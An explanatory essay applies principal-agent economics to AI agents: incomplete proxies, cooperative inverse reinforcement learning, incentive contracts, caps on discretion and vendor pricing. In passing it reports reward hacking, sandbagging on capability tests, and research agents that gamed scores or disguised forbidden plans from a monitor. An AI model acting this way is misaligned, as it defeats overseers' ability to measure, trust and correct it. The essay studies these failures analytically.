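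An agent's reach can also hurt the principal. Averaging over likely problems needs the most care here, because a rare loss can outweigh the usual gains. Suppose write access to the customer database would let the booking firm's agent make repairs worth an extra $30 per task. If one task in 100,000 ends with the loss of the database, at a cost of $5 million, the access costs an average of $50 per task. The firm should keep the agent but deny it write access, even if the first 10,000 tasks would probably have gone without incident.

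## Giving the agent the principal's goals

In the noisy-expert example, a loyal Bob would have earned Alice the full 2.33 without any supervision or bonus. The most direct way to eliminate agency cost is to build an agent that wants what its principal wants. Principals try to shape people's goals too. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, mention managers and military leaders who try to inspire their subordinates, and parents who try to instil the right goals in their children. They describe incentives as a workaround for principals who can't change an agent's goals directly. The developer of an AI system can change its goals directly, though not precisely.

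### From a wish to an action

Korinek and Balwit split the task into three steps, each of which can go wrong. The principal has to identify goals that would lead to the actions she wants, then convey those goals to the agent, and the agent has to turn them into the right actions.

At the first step, the principal may state only part of what she wants. In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network. He tells it to maximise user engagement, and is dismayed when it also increases political polarisation. A more obedient agent would not have helped, because Mark's instruction left out polarisation. People weigh many goals against one another without noticing, so they easily name one and forget the rest.

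At the second step, the agent may misunderstand. Tim is getting ready to go out at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone wakes his boss instead of his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". A human assistant would have known not to call a work contact at that hour. Language models now handle context much better than phone assistants did in 2022, but they still can't use facts that nobody has given them.

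At the third step, the agent may have the right goal and still act wrongly. Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program picks up the bias anyway, through names, addresses and schools. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of implementation, though one could equally say that Ted conveyed his goal badly by just deleting a column. They concede that the steps can't be cleanly separated.

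The principal can't avoid the problem by dictating every action, because an agent is useful when it has more skill, knowledge or time than the principal, and it needs some freedom to use them. If its goals are wrong, the same freedom lets it do damage.

### Incomplete instructions

In economics, the first two steps work perfectly under a complete contingent contract, an ideal that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation when a developer trains an AI system by reinforcement learning. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write a complete contract. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens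 if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons:

| Why gaps remain | In a contract with a person | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresees every case | The pea contract leaves out hurricanes | The designer never imagines an obstacle in a robot's path |
| Covering more cases costs too much | Lawyers skip unlikely events | Engineers skip unlikely situations |
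| Some things resist description or proof | A court can't tell whether a mechanic's diagnosis was honest | No known training method can teach what the designer wants |
| Better information will arrive later | The parties plan to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide | The developer plans to revise the reward after release |

OpenAI, for example, trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the points it scored. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors in the reward as routine and largely unavoidable, so they think designers should plan for them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract would need the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many possible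 outputs to go through.

But human contracts are just as incomplete, and people still hire one another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes walks around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it or lose future work if she broke it, and she would feel ashamed. Law and custom add terms to her contract that neither party wrote down.

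Their main conjecture is that any robust solution for AI will need something similar. The system would have to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count this against those actions. A fixed rule such as "don't break things" isn't enough. If the boxes contain medical supplies for trauma patients, people would accept a broken vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Learning one user's preferences isn't enough either, because norms belong to a community.

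This requires knowing the norms and giving them weight. Knowing them is probably the easier part for a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The mover gives them weight because she fears penalties and has a conscience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think external penalties are hard to transfer to AI systems. They propose something closer to a conscience, a built-in loss whenever the system predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful, but they don't show how to train this.

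### The operator's goals and society's

Norms can conflict with what the principal wants. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, in which it also takes into account everyone else it affects. In a second version of the recommendation example, Mark learns about the polarisation and carries on. The system and its effects are unchanged, but since Mark no longer minds, the failure is now one of social alignment only.

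Agency cost, as defined here, includes only failures of direct alignment. Suppose the booking firm asks its agent to hide the button that cancels a subscription, and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to treat customers fairly. The money the firm loses as a result is a residual loss, although most customers would be glad the agent refused. An agent willing to hide the button would have a lower agency cost, so people other than the principal have reason to object to an agency cost of exactly zero.

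Aligning an agent with society instead of its operator raises the problem of what society wants. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so majority preference gives the agent no consistent ranking to follow. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty is general. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. People agree about many important choices, such as saving lives, although larger groups agree on less. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which society broadly agrees.

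Society already imposes norms on operators, which constrain AI systems indirectly. Korinek and Balwit want some norms to apply directly to the systems as well, to cover cases where operators ignore the rules or haven't managed to align their systems even with their own wishes. Enforcement may even become easier, since an inspector can test a lending algorithm for bias more readily than the separate decisions of many loan officers.

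### Optimising an incomplete proxy

Even with a single principal whose goals nobody disputes, leaving something out of the instructions can do a lot of harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this happens. In its model, the principal cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. She gives the agent a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, which covers only some of the attributes. The agent improves the proxy as far as it can.

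Suppose the booking firm's agent has ten hours to split between a hours of repairs that customers notice and b hours of tidying the code to make later repairs easier. The true value to the firm is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either job adds less than the one before, but the proxy measures only a.

| Visible repairs (a) | Tidying (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 1 | 4.00 |
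| 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 10 | 3.16 |

If the firm starts with one hour on visible repairs, the true value rises until the hours are equal, and a manager who watched only this stage would conclude that the proxy was good. The value then falls to 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the last row. If the proxy always rises with the attributes it covers, and the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little more of an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise the proxy. This outcome need not leave the principal worse off than before. If the firm had started with one hour on each job and eight hours idle, the value would have risen from 2 to 3.16.

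The model's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

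The second theorem concerns unlimited losses. Let s be the list of attributes, U(s) the true value, and C(s) ≤ 0 the condition that resources suffice. Both U and C are continuous and rise with every attribute. The theorem requires that

for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact

Roughly, "compact" means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value down to u or lower, however low u is, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause such losses.

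The ten-hour example can't produce unlimited losses because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on tidying. Suppose instead that b measures the state of the code, which can keep falling below zero, and that the true value is 2 − 2^(−a) − 2^(−b), again with a + b = 10. An even split gives a true value of about 1.94. As a increases from there, the proxy keeps rising, but the true value falls to about −30 at a = 15 and b = −5, and to about −1,022 at a = 20 and b = −10.

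The result holds for every method of optimisation, but it assumes that the agent continues to the limit. A maintenance agent that stops once it has closed the day's reports may never get past the stage where the proxy works. The result also assumes that the omitted attributes have no weight in the agent's goal. If the agent in the ten-hour example gives tidying half its true weight, it spends eight hours on repairs and two on tidying, for a value of 4.24. The loss is then 0.23 instead of 1.31.

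Measuring everything roughly can therefore be much better than measuring one thing exactly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest something similar for a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its designers could also reward it for the network's size, advertising revenue and success in keeping employees, and penalise it for bad publicity. Offensive tags would probably worsen all of these, and so lower the system's reward even if nobody had thought to forbid them.

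Some evidence suggests that stronger optimisation makes the problem worse in trained systems. Kolt quotes Alexander Pan and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

### Two remedies for an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the agent leave everything outside the proxy unchanged. Suppose the firm starts with one hour on repairs, four on tidying and five idle. An agent that may not change the tidying hours puts the five idle hours into repairs and raises the value from 3 to 4.45, close to the best possible 4.47. But if all ten hours are already in use, it has none to add to repairs. The agent would also need to recognise the omitted attributes to protect them, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult when the attributes are numerous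 and unknown.

The other remedy is for the principal to return at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, her safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might accept an enormous loss in an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes resources from one attribute only to benefit another. The principal can then guarantee small improvements if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

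sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much true value the principal gains from each additional unit of resources put into it. With one hour on repairs and nine on tidying, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.17, so the firm should reward repairs. The firm should stop the agent at five hours each, where the sensitivities are equal. The agent overshoots if the firm checks too rarely, so the guarantee depends on the agent changing things slowly relative to how often the firm checks. The agent must also let the firm change the agent's goal.

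Under somewhat stronger assumptions about U and C, combining the two remedies reaches the true optimum. At each check, the principal includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. But the firm then pays for the restriction and the repeated inspections instead of bearing the residual loss. The principal also has to know her own sensitivities at every check, so the first of Korinek and Balwit's steps is still necessary.

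### A shared payoff that only the human knows

Another approach gives the agent no fixed proxy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on what the human values, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might value and learns from what she does. If she wants coffee, the robot's goal should become that she has coffee, not that it has coffee itself.

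The players' goals don't conflict, so any remaining cost must come from missing information. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth between 0 and 1 to the human, and a staple is worth 1 minus that amount. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

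Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.90. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 from her own output and gains 4.10 from the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

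At the edges of this range, signalling lowers her payoff by about 0.11. Just outside it, such as when a paperclip is worth 0.445, a fully informed robot would still make 50 of each. But telling it so would lower her payoff by more than the better choice would add, so she makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more. Even with identical payoffs and perfect play, she loses a little by communicating and sometimes bears a small residual loss. Both losses are tiny here because the robot has only three options, and three signals are nearly enough to choose among them.

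Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated the game on a grid. A simulated human steered a robot for the first half, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. When the human acted as an expert, she steered it straight to the most valuable spot and kept it there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A human acting as a teacher also steered it to the other valuable area. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robots with a teacher performed better on every measure.

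The robot also has to interpret its teacher correctly. It learned nothing if it assumed that she moved at random. If it assumed that she never made a mistake, it couldn't distinguish between the many preferences that would have produced the same path. It did best with an assumption in between. The teacher and the robot face a coordination problem, and the best solution assumes that they have already agreed on what each action means. A person who doesn't know that the robot is learning from her will make her two staples without intending them as a signal.

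Computing good strategies is difficult too, although *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor. Its method also works when the human doesn't act perfectly rationally.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for aligning values in complex cases. He reasons that principal–agent problems come mainly from unequal information, and that only language can transfer enough information to solve them, because a limited vocabulary and a few rules of grammar let people express an unlimited number of things. Language is plausibly necessary, but it isn't sufficient. An agent with other goals can use it to mislead, and a principal who hasn't worked out what she wants can't put it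 into words.

### How many messages agreement takes

Talking takes time, and Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much of it two or more cooperative parties might need. For each task, they want to estimate some quantity between 0 and 1, such as how good a given repair would be. They begin with different beliefs and take turns sending messages. They count as aligned when their estimates differ by no more than ε, with probability above 1 − δ. For N parties and M tasks, where a task has at most D possible situations, the number of messages they need is at most a constant multiple of

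MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For one person, one agent and one task, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The problem is D, because a repair that depends on thirty yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ possible situations, more than a billion. If both parties start with the same beliefs, D disappears. Nayebi cites an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showing that the number of messages is then at most a constant multiple of 1/(δε²), however many situations there are. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 times the constant.

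An upper bound shows how many messages are enough, but showing that alignment is inherently slow requires a lower bound. Nayebi gives one, and concludes from it that no method can speed up alignment once the number of tasks or parties grows exponentially. He finds further exponential slowdowns when computing power is limited and messages are noisy. He regards his assumptions as a best case, since the parties are rational and want to cooperate.

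These results don't show that the booking firm will have trouble instructing its agent. The firm has one agent and a moderate number of tasks, and it doesn't need an agreed estimate for a billion situations, most of which will never occur. Engineers also describe repairs with general rules, and a rule such as "never charge a customer twice" settles an enormous number of situations. Nayebi himself looks for ways to avoid the explosion in the number of situations. As with Herrmann and colleagues' theorem about delegating every decision, much of the difficulty comes from how much the principal demands.

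The results are also about beliefs. In the model, the parties have agreed on what to estimate and want to reach agreement, so it does not cover an agent that understands the firm perfectly but pursues something else.

### What training achieves

The robot in the cooperative game has the right goal by assumption, but developers have to train a language model to have it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do part of this work. They chose ten failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a proxy for what the user wants instead of doing what the user wants.

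For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct it in a small open model. They read the research literature, devised a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. They could keep trying for up to 48 hours, but they weren't allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

The score was a proxy, so Chen and colleagues took precautions against the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The score combined three to five tests of the same failure by a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on one test and none of it on another has an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't score well if they neglected a test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge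 or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one further test secret. When the agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

With the full set of tests, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the secret test. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The corrected models also behaved better in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure.

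But the failures didn't disappear. In two comparisons on the tendency to agree with users, each based on single runs, the complete set-up closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. It needed only about 2,400 examples. But the 65% is probably inflated, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

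Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. Still, if such methods hold up, changing an agent's goals could become much cheaper.

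Using one agent to correct another is also delegation and has its own agency cost. A monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it had imitated the format of the tests in its training data, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one category). None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

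The experiment measured behaviour, so it can't establish whether a corrected model has different goals or has only learned to act differently in situations like the tests. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo. Some failures may appear only after days of independent work, so each attempt to correct them would take far longer than 30 minutes. The agents would also have no score to improve for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

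## Incentives, penalties and limits on what the agent may do

Training can bring an agent's goals closer to the principal's, but nobody can yet confirm that the two match. A contract changes what the agent gains from each choice without changing its goals. Under some conditions, this removes agency cost entirely.

Suppose the booking firm hires its freelance programmer for another repair. Careful work costs her 10 in effort, and the repair then holds with probability 0.9. If she works carelessly, she bears no cost and the probability falls to 0.3. The firm gains 100 if the repair holds and nothing otherwise. Everyone can see whether the fault comes back, but the firm can't see how carefully she works. Care adds 60 to the expected value at a cost of 10, so in the first best she works carefully, and the two sides together earn an expected 90 − 10 = 80.

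### Selling the project to the agent

The firm can reach the first best by selling her the project. She pays 80 up front and receives the full 100 if the repair holds. Careful work leaves her with 90 − 10 − 80 = 0 on average, and careless work with 30 − 80 = −50. She still dislikes the effort, but she works carefully because she now bears the whole loss from carelessness. The firm gets its 80 without having to watch her.

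The firm can charge her 80 only if she has the money and is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain. One time in ten, a careful repair fails anyway and she loses 90. If she would need an extra 15 to accept that risk, the firm can charge only 65. It could take back some of the risk by promising her less than the full 100, but then she would have less reason to be careful.

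The timing of the sale also matters. In the earlier example, the job is worth 320 and costs her either 200 or 300. If she signs before she learns her cost, the firm can sell her the job for 70, which is all the profit the job earns on average. If she already knows that her cost is 300, she would gain only 20 from the job, so she refuses to pay 70.

### Rare but severe penalties

In the 1970s, the economist James Mirrlees found a way to get close to the first best even when the agent dislikes risk. The principal pays a flat fee and imposes a very severe penalty if the result is so bad that an agent who made the effort would almost never produce it.

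Suppose the firm gives the programmer's work a score equal to her effort plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. To keep her at the desired effort, the threat of the penalty has to be worth 1 to her for each extra unit of effort. The firm can set the threshold for the penalty at different distances below the score it expects:

| Threshold, in standard deviations below the expected score | Chance of a penalty despite full effort | Penalty needed | Average penalty she bears |
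|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 7,470 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 165 million | 0.16 |

The firm has to raise her fee to cover the average penalty, so the last column shows what the scheme costs. This cost tends to zero as the threshold falls, because the worse a score is, the stronger the evidence that she didn't try. The table measures penalties by how bad they are for her, which already accounts for her dislike of risk.

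The scheme assumes that there is no limit to how much she can suffer, that a court will enforce the penalty, and that the firm knows the probability of events it has never seen. The last assumption is fragile. If an outage ruins one score in a thousand however hard she works, a terrible score is no longer strong evidence of low effort. The average penalty is then lowest, at about 0.41, when the threshold is about 2.4 standard deviations below the expected score.

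### The rent of an agent who cannot pay

Most programmers can't pay 165 million, and many can't pay 80 in advance. Economists call this limited liability. In the extreme case, the firm can pay her a bonus w if the repair holds but can't take anything from her if it fails. With effort cost e and success probabilities h with effort and l without it, she makes the effort only if

hw − e ≥ lw, so w ≥ e/(h − l)

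The smallest sufficient bonus gives her an expected payment of h·e/(h − l). After she subtracts her effort cost, her agency rent is

h·e/(h − l) − e = l·e/(h − l)

For h = 0.9, l = 0.3 and e = 10, the bonus is 16.67. She receives 15 on average for effort that costs her 10, so her rent is 5. If she could pay a penalty, the firm would offer her 11.67 for a repair that holds and charge her 5 for one that fails. She would be just as careful and would receive 10 on average.

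Here too, the firm may cause a residual loss by avoiding the rent. Suppose a lasting repair is worth only 20. Care would still raise the joint gain from 6 to 8, but the firm would keep only 18 − 15 = 3 if it paid the bonus, compared with an expected 6 from a careless repair without one. It therefore pays no bonus, and a joint gain of 2 is lost. This happens whenever a lasting repair is worth between 16.67 and 25. Repeated contracts can reduce the problem, since an agent with no money can still lose future work.

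The rent depends heavily on l, the chance that careless work succeeds. If careless work never succeeds, success proves that she was careful, and the rent is zero. If careless work succeeds 80% of the time, the rent rises to 80, because care improves her chances very little and only a large bonus makes it worth her while. Tests that a quick patch usually passes are therefore a poor basis for pay.

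### Work that is only partly measurable

So far we have assumed that a single result captures everything the firm wants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying an agent for one task then affects the others, because the more time she spends on the paid task, the less she has for the rest.

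In the earlier example of visible repairs and tidying, the best division of ten hours was five and five, for a value of 4.47. Suppose the programmer is happy to work ten hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she divides them as the firm asks. If the firm adds even a tiny bonus for visible repairs, she spends all ten hours on them and the value falls to 3.16. To make up for the neglected tidying, the bonus would have to get her to do more than twenty hours of repairs.

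This helps explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even though some of their work is easy to count. A fixed wage works only if employees are willing to work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the job between two people, with one paid per repair and the other paid a flat fee for tidying.

A deployed AI agent doesn't need a bonus to keep working. But a developer who trains it by reinforcement learning has to reward something measurable, which can distort the agent's behavior just as a bonus can distort an employee's.

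### Limiting the agent's choices instead of paying it

A principal who can't pay the agent can still decide which actions to permit. *Optimally Biased Expertise* credits Holmström with this idea too, in work from 1980.

Suppose the booking firm's agent decides each weekend how much spare server capacity to rent. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent can observe it, but the agent's target is always b higher, perhaps because its training penalized outages more than waste. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and what the agent rents. If the agent chooses freely, it rents b too much, and the loss is b².

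With a cap of c, the agent rents its preferred amount until it reaches the cap, and c after that. The average loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers the weekends when the cap doesn't bind, and the second covers the rest. For a bias of up to one half, the loss is lowest at c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Loss with free choice | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
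|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

A cap removes only 13% of the loss when the bias is 0.1, because it changes the agent's choice on few weekends. At a bias of 0.5, it removes two thirds of the loss but also all of the agent's discretion, since the agent would always choose at least 0.5. Some loss remains under the cap for any bias above zero.

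Even the best cap sometimes prevents the right action. With a bias of 0.25, the firm needs more than the permitted 0.75 on a quarter of all weekends. As *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains, both sides would prefer a higher action on those weekends, but raising the cap would also let the agent go higher when the principal didn't want it to.

That paper shows that combining decisions can help. Suppose the agent rents servers in two regions, with independent needs and a bias of two thirds in each. If the firm treats the decisions separately, it does best to delegate neither and always rent 0.5 in each region, for a total loss of 1/6. But if it fixes the total at 1 and lets the agent divide it, the loss falls to 1/12. The agent wants the same excess in both regions, so the bias cancels out and the agent divides the capacity exactly as the firm would. This wouldn't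 work if the agent favoured one region.

Restrictions can also make an agent gather more information. If a principal forbids the safe default, the agent has to find out which of the riskier actions is best. *Optimally Biased Expertise* attributes this result to earlier work and presents a setting where it fails. In that setting, no action is safe, and forbidding the action most likely to be right loses more in the cases where it is right than the extra information is worth.

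The best cap depends on how often each need arises, which the firm may not know. *Random Cap* (2026) shows that, under squared losses and a constant bias, a principal who wants the best guaranteed result should then draw the cap at random. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the bias changes steadily with the state, and the principal usually guarantees the agent some default actions and randomises how much further discretion it gets.

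### When the principal doesn't know the agent's bias

The firm also has to know b to set the cap at 1 − b. With AI systems, no one knows for certain what the agent's bias is or what the agent can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a developer who tests an agent before deciding what to permit. An agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

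If more capable agents are also less biased, the developer gives wider permissions to agents that pass its tests, so capable agents have no reason to fail on purpose. The developer then does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias from the start, although the caps themselves still cause a loss.

If more capable agents are more biased, the developer would want to restrict the agents that pass tests of ability. Those agents would do better to fail, so the tests reveal nothing useful, and the best the developer can do is set the same limits for all agents. Whether tests help to set permissions therefore depends on how ability and bias are related. This result assumes that one determines the other and that the developer already knows which actions agents can take. Unforeseen actions are a further problem, which grows as agents become more capable.

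### What a reward is for an AI system

The programmer values money and dislikes effort. Bergemann and colleagues offer two ways to understand an AI system's preferences. On the literal reading, they come from the rewards in training, although training is so complicated that the result is often opaque. On the other reading, "preferences" is only shorthand for choices consistent enough to describe as maximising something.

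Unlike a wage, a reward in training changes what the agent will do in future, whether or not the agent gains anything from it. The mathematics can still be similar. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, as a contract in which the score replaces the payment. A second term penalises answers that depart too far from what the original model would have written, which acts somewhat like a cost of effort. Scores can't be negative or exceed a maximum, and this restriction plays the same role as limited liability.

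Those limits on scores are a design choice, since a developer can award as many points as it likes. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded. In one of their benchmark cases, this lets a designer bring about any outcome with several agents that hold different beliefs about one another. The designer scores each agent's reports about the others, then sets rewards that cancel whatever the agent would have gained by disobeying. The programmer's rent disappears because points are free. But the agents in this model are assumed to care about points, and they have sophisticated beliefs about one another that current systems may lack.

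Mirrlees's penalties also seem hard to use in training. A person can fear a penalty she has only read about, but reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to rewards it has received. If the penalty occurs once in a billion attempts, a training run will probably never include it. Developers could stage such cases, but then the agent may learn to behave well only in situations that look staged.

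The principal can still tell an agent about consequences once it is in use. Kolt doubted that fines would deter a system that places no value on money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that fines can deter an agent, even without special training, as long as they affect its ability to achieve its goals and it learns about them. For example, an agent that needs its budget to finish a repair job has a reason to avoid a fine that would use up that budget. The paper comes with an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal incentives change.

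In other experiments, incentives influenced language models, though unreliably. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an online shopping task by Phelps and Ranson (2023) in which the models' choices varied with who knew what. Sometimes a model's earlier alignment training outweighed what its immediate user wanted. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds to a contract instead of assuming that it responds optimally.

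An agent's response to payoffs described in its instructions may be a poor guide to how it would act over months of real work. A fine next month won't deter an agent whose only goal is to close today's report. An agent that does want to avoid fines has a reason to hide its mistakes, as a person would.

### Paying the vendor

The software's vendor is easier to motivate, because it wants money and has some to lose. But the usual pricing gives it poor incentives. Many vendors charge per token, the word fragment that language models read and write. Sreenivas and Larson explain in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) that a vendor paid this way earns more if its system writes at length or thinks too long about easy problems. The vendor can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. To counter such substitution, Eden Saig and colleagues had earlier designed payments that are based on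 measured quality and work even if the customer doesn't know the vendor's costs.

In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the customer sees only the quality of the result and pays the vendor a share α of its value. The vendor secretly chooses a model and how many tokens to spend. Quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off at a ceiling M. If a token costs c relative to the value of the task, and k measures how quickly quality rises, the vendor spends nothing unless its share exceeds

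τ = c/(Mk)

Above this level, the agent produces work of quality M(1 − τ/α). A larger share α therefore improves the work but leaves the customer a smaller fraction of its value. The customer does best by offering α = √τ.

Suppose M = 100 and τ = 0.04. The customer offers 20%, the vendor delivers a quality of 80, and the customer keeps 64. The vendor receives 16 and spends 6.4 of it on tokens. In the first best, quality would be 96 and the joint gain 83.1. The actual joint gain is 73.6, so 11.5% of the possible gain is lost. Sreenivas and Larson call this loss the agency cost, although it includes only the residual loss because observing quality is free in the basic model.

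If tokens become 400 times cheaper, the loss falls to about 0.9% of the possible gain, and it approaches zero as tokens get cheaper still. The absolute loss also falls, from 9.6 to 0.9. If token prices stay the same and the task instead becomes 400 times more valuable, the loss is again 0.9% of the possible gain, but the absolute loss grows about fortyfold.

The vendor's choice of model is less gradual, because it switches from the cheap model to the better one only when its share of the value passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to small open models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. For two of Meta's Llama models on the mathematics questions, they calculated a threshold of 37%, and a learning algorithm in the role of the vendor switched at 41%. For another pair, the threshold was 133%, so the vendor would use the cheap model even if it received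 the whole value. The better model in that pair was too expensive because it used nearly a thousand tokens per question before its first correct answers.

These experiments show that a simple profit-maximising program can find the choices the theory predicts, but not how vendors behave, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, mostly to make a switch occur. When three larger language models took the vendor's role, they chose roughly the right model but used too few tokens.

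Selling the project works in this model as well. The vendor pays 83.1 in advance and keeps the whole value of the work, so it has an incentive to choose the best model and the right number of tokens. Sreenivas and Larson consider this unrealistic and show that if the vendor can't pay in advance, the customer goes back to sharing the value. But a large vendor can pay, unlike the programmer or the software. A warranty that reimburses the booking firm for botched repairs would have part of the same effect. The larger obstacle is agreeing on quality, because the firm and its vendor could easily disagree about how good a repair was, whereas a mathematics question has a known answer.

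If the customer pays a fixed amount each time it measures quality, the best share doesn't change. The customer stops delegating if the measurement costs more than the customer would otherwise keep, which is 64 in the example.

### Market prices as discipline

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers a firm that can't write any contract of this kind. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, though the paper presents his own views. In his model, a firm's owner hands computing capacity A to an AI agent. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test, and uses the rest for real work. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

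m·Π(A − b) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

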